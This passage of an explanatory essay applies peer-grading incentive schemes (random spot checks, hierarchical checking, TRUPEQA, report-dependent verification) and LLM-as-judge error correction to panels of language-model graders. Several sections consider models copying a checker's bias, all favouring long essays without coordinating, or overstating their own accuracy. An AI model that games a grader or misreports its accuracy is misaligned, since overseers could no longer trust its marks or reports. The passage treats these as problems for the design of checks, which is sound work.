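where *C* is the cost of reviewing and *α* is the weight of the reviewing mark. In their example, a review takes five minutes, reviewing counts for a quarter of the overall mark, and the tolerance is one point out of ten. The probability must then be at least 0.5. In a class of 100 where everyone reviews five submissions, the instructor can achieve this by grading 13. The example counts the time for only one review, so it probably understates how many checks are necessary.

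Across 93 assignments without instructor checks, 24.3% of students gave top marks to everything they reviewed, compared with 11.3% across 31 assignments with checks. De Alfaro and colleagues' conclusion that unjustified top marks effectively ceased seems too strong, because when instructors reviewed top marks, their own mark was within 10% of the student's in only 73.3% of cases. Instructors also chose whether to use the checks, so the classes may have differed in other ways.

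The instructor's work under this scheme grows with the size of the class. To avoid this, de Alfaro and colleagues propose a hierarchy in which the instructor checks a few students, who check others, and so on. Each student grades one submission that the person above also grades, without knowing which one it is. If each person checks *K* others, the penalty for being caught must exceed *K* times the effort saved by not reading. An asker could arrange language models in the same way, with a person checking one strong model that checks several cheaper ones. But if the strong model has a bias that the person doesn't notice, the cheaper models will be rewarded for copying it.

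A third scheme needs no checks and rewards students for agreeing with one another while giving varied marks. It assumes that students base their marks only on quality. De Alfaro and colleagues argue that students would never agree to a plan that arbitrarily gave some of them low marks. This is less reassuring for language models, which could all favour long essays without coordinating.

### Correcting a grader's bias

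*Incentivizing Effort and Precision in Peer Grading* (Chakraborty, Jindal and Nath, 2018) uses checked papers to correct the grades as well as to reward the graders. Its method, TRUPEQA, hides papers that the instructor has already graded among those that each student reviews. A student's marks on these papers show how harsh and consistent she is. If they average one point too low, the method adds a point to the marks she gives other papers. It also gives more weight to consistent graders, and gives a bonus to those who bring the final mark closer to the correct one.

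The researchers compared TRUPEQA with taking the median mark, the usual method in large online courses. They ran one session of each in an introductory computing course, with 42 students using TRUPEQA and 27 using the median. Students competed for cash prizes based on their total scores, so they could gain by marking others down. The marks they gave were close to correct in the first of three rounds, but by the third were too low by 13% to 15% of the available points under TRUPEQA and 16% to 17% under the median.

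TRUPEQA therefore did little to stop students from marking harshly, but it corrected most of the effect. In the third round, the median gave 4 of 27 students a mark that was too low, while TRUPEQA gave 1 of 42 a wrong mark, half a point too high. A smaller share of students also asked for regrading under TRUPEQA (3 of 42, against 4 of 27). Chakraborty and colleagues call this difference significant, but with such small groups it could easily be due to chance.

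### Checking high claims more often

The schemes so far randomly choose which items to check. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) make the chance of a check depend on the report. In their main example, students report their own scores on a home exam, and the teacher can call some of them in for a supervised retake.

The teacher sets a cutoff, say 60%. Anyone who reports 60% or less gets 60% without a check. If a student reports a higher score *t*, the teacher checks it with probability (*t* − 0.6) / *t* and gives a zero if it is false. For a report of 90%, that probability is 1/3, so a student who falsely claims 90% gets 90% × 2/3 = 60% on average, no more than she could get without lying.

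This method gives weak students higher marks than they deserve. Raising the cutoff inflates their marks further but reduces the number of checks. Meir and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this trade-off if honesty must always be a best choice and honest students must never lose marks. If scores were distributed as they are on the SAT, a US college admissions test, the teacher could check 20% of students and overstate the average score by less than 5 percentage points.

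An asker could use the same idea when models state how accurate they are and the most accurate get more influence. But a few essays give only a noisy measure of accuracy, so an honest model can appear to have overstated its accuracy through bad luck. Meir and colleagues' simplest method for noisy checks tests each model with probability equal to its claimed accuracy. An untested model receives its claim plus 0.25, and a tested one receives twice its measured accuracy, minus 0.75. A model that is right 80% of the time then receives 0.89 on average if it claims 80%, and 0.85 if it claims to be perfect. However, if the models' true accuracies were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the asker would have to test half of them.

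### Measuring a panel's errors

The same checked items can correct a panel's overall result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating two rates from them. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly positive items that the judge accepts, and *specificity* is the share of truly negative items that it rejects. The corrected share of positive items is

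(share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a panel says that 60% of 1,000 restaurants suit large groups. A trusted assessor visits 200 others and finds that half are suitable. The panel accepts 90 of the 100 suitable restaurants and rejects 70 of the 100 unsuitable ones. The corrected share of suitable restaurants among the 1,000 is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 50%. Because agents can make the same errors, the asker should measure the error rates of the panel's final verdict instead of combining its members' error rates.

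The uncertainty comes from both sets of restaurants. Lee and colleagues' basic variance formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 60%. Narrowing the interval to 10 percentage points wide would take about 640 visits, even if the panel judged an unlimited number of restaurants.

If the assessor had instead visited 200 restaurants chosen at random from the 1,000 and found half of them suitable, the interval would be only about 43% to 57%, without using the panel. Lee and colleagues work out when the panel is worth using. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons met their condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on an easier benchmark. Stronger current models may meet it more often.

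Another advantage of a panel is that the asker can reuse its measured error rates to correct later batches, even if the share of suitable restaurants changes, as long as the panel makes each kind of error at the same rate. This corrects only the overall share, so the asker still won't know which restaurants the panel misjudged. If the asker has trained the models on some checked items, it should measure their errors on different ones.

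### Reliability figures that mislead

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested three statistics that seem to measure a judge's reliability without any checked items. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against checklists of ten points. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct marks were known, and calculated each statistic for both the model's marks and the correct ones. The ranges in the table cover pass marks of four to seven points.

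| Statistic | What it describes | Claude's marks | Correct marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | How consistently the checklist points rank the answers | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Dependability index | Squared distances from the pass mark | 0.52–0.74 | 0.54–0.68 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | Whether a pass or fail would survive a different checklist | 0.75–0.88 | 0.75–0.85 |
| Agreement with the correct pass or fail | The judge's accuracy | 0.90–0.96 | 1 |

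A perfect judge would score poorly on the first three statistics, because they depend heavily on the answers and the checklist. In simulations with the model's error rate fixed at 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

The checked answers were much more informative. Claude's marks were too generous, since it gave credit for 10.4% of the points missing from an answer but overlooked only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so the asker can see which lines to rewrite. Zhu recommends reporting both error rates, with confidence intervals that allow for several answers sharing a question.

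### What "trusted" means for taste

If a trusted grader only makes random errors, the bonus still works but has to be larger. Suppose the trusted grader judges essays correctly 75% of the time and a careful agent 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on 65% of essays, so reading raises the chance of a match by only 15 percentage points, and the bonus must exceed 133 instead of 67. Bias is a worse problem, because if the grader prefers long essays, the bonus rewards agents for preferring them too.

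For matters of taste, it can be unclear whether a grader is biased or just has different preferences. Lee and colleagues avoid the question by assuming that people agree or have a set procedure for resolving disagreements. Park and Han's raters often disagreed about natural phrasing in essays, so an asker can't assume agreement there.

The asker therefore has to decide whose judgement counts. For a course grade, it could be the teacher responsible for the course. For search results, it could be the shopper who typed the query, or a sample of shoppers who want the cheapest jacket. The measured error rate is then how often the panel differs from that person or group, and reporting it as the panel's error rate on quality in general would be misleading.

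It also helps to have two trusted people grade some of the same items separately. If two teachers agree on only 70% of essays, an agent that matches one of them 70% of the time may be as good a substitute for that teacher as the other teacher is. If the asker wants to preserve the teachers' different tastes, it should measure the panel against each teacher separately, because an average could describe a preference that neither has.

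For startups, a senior investor's opinion is a weaker basis for checks because it is itself a forecast. Rewarding agents for matching it would teach them to predict the investor's opinions, including any bias towards confident founders.
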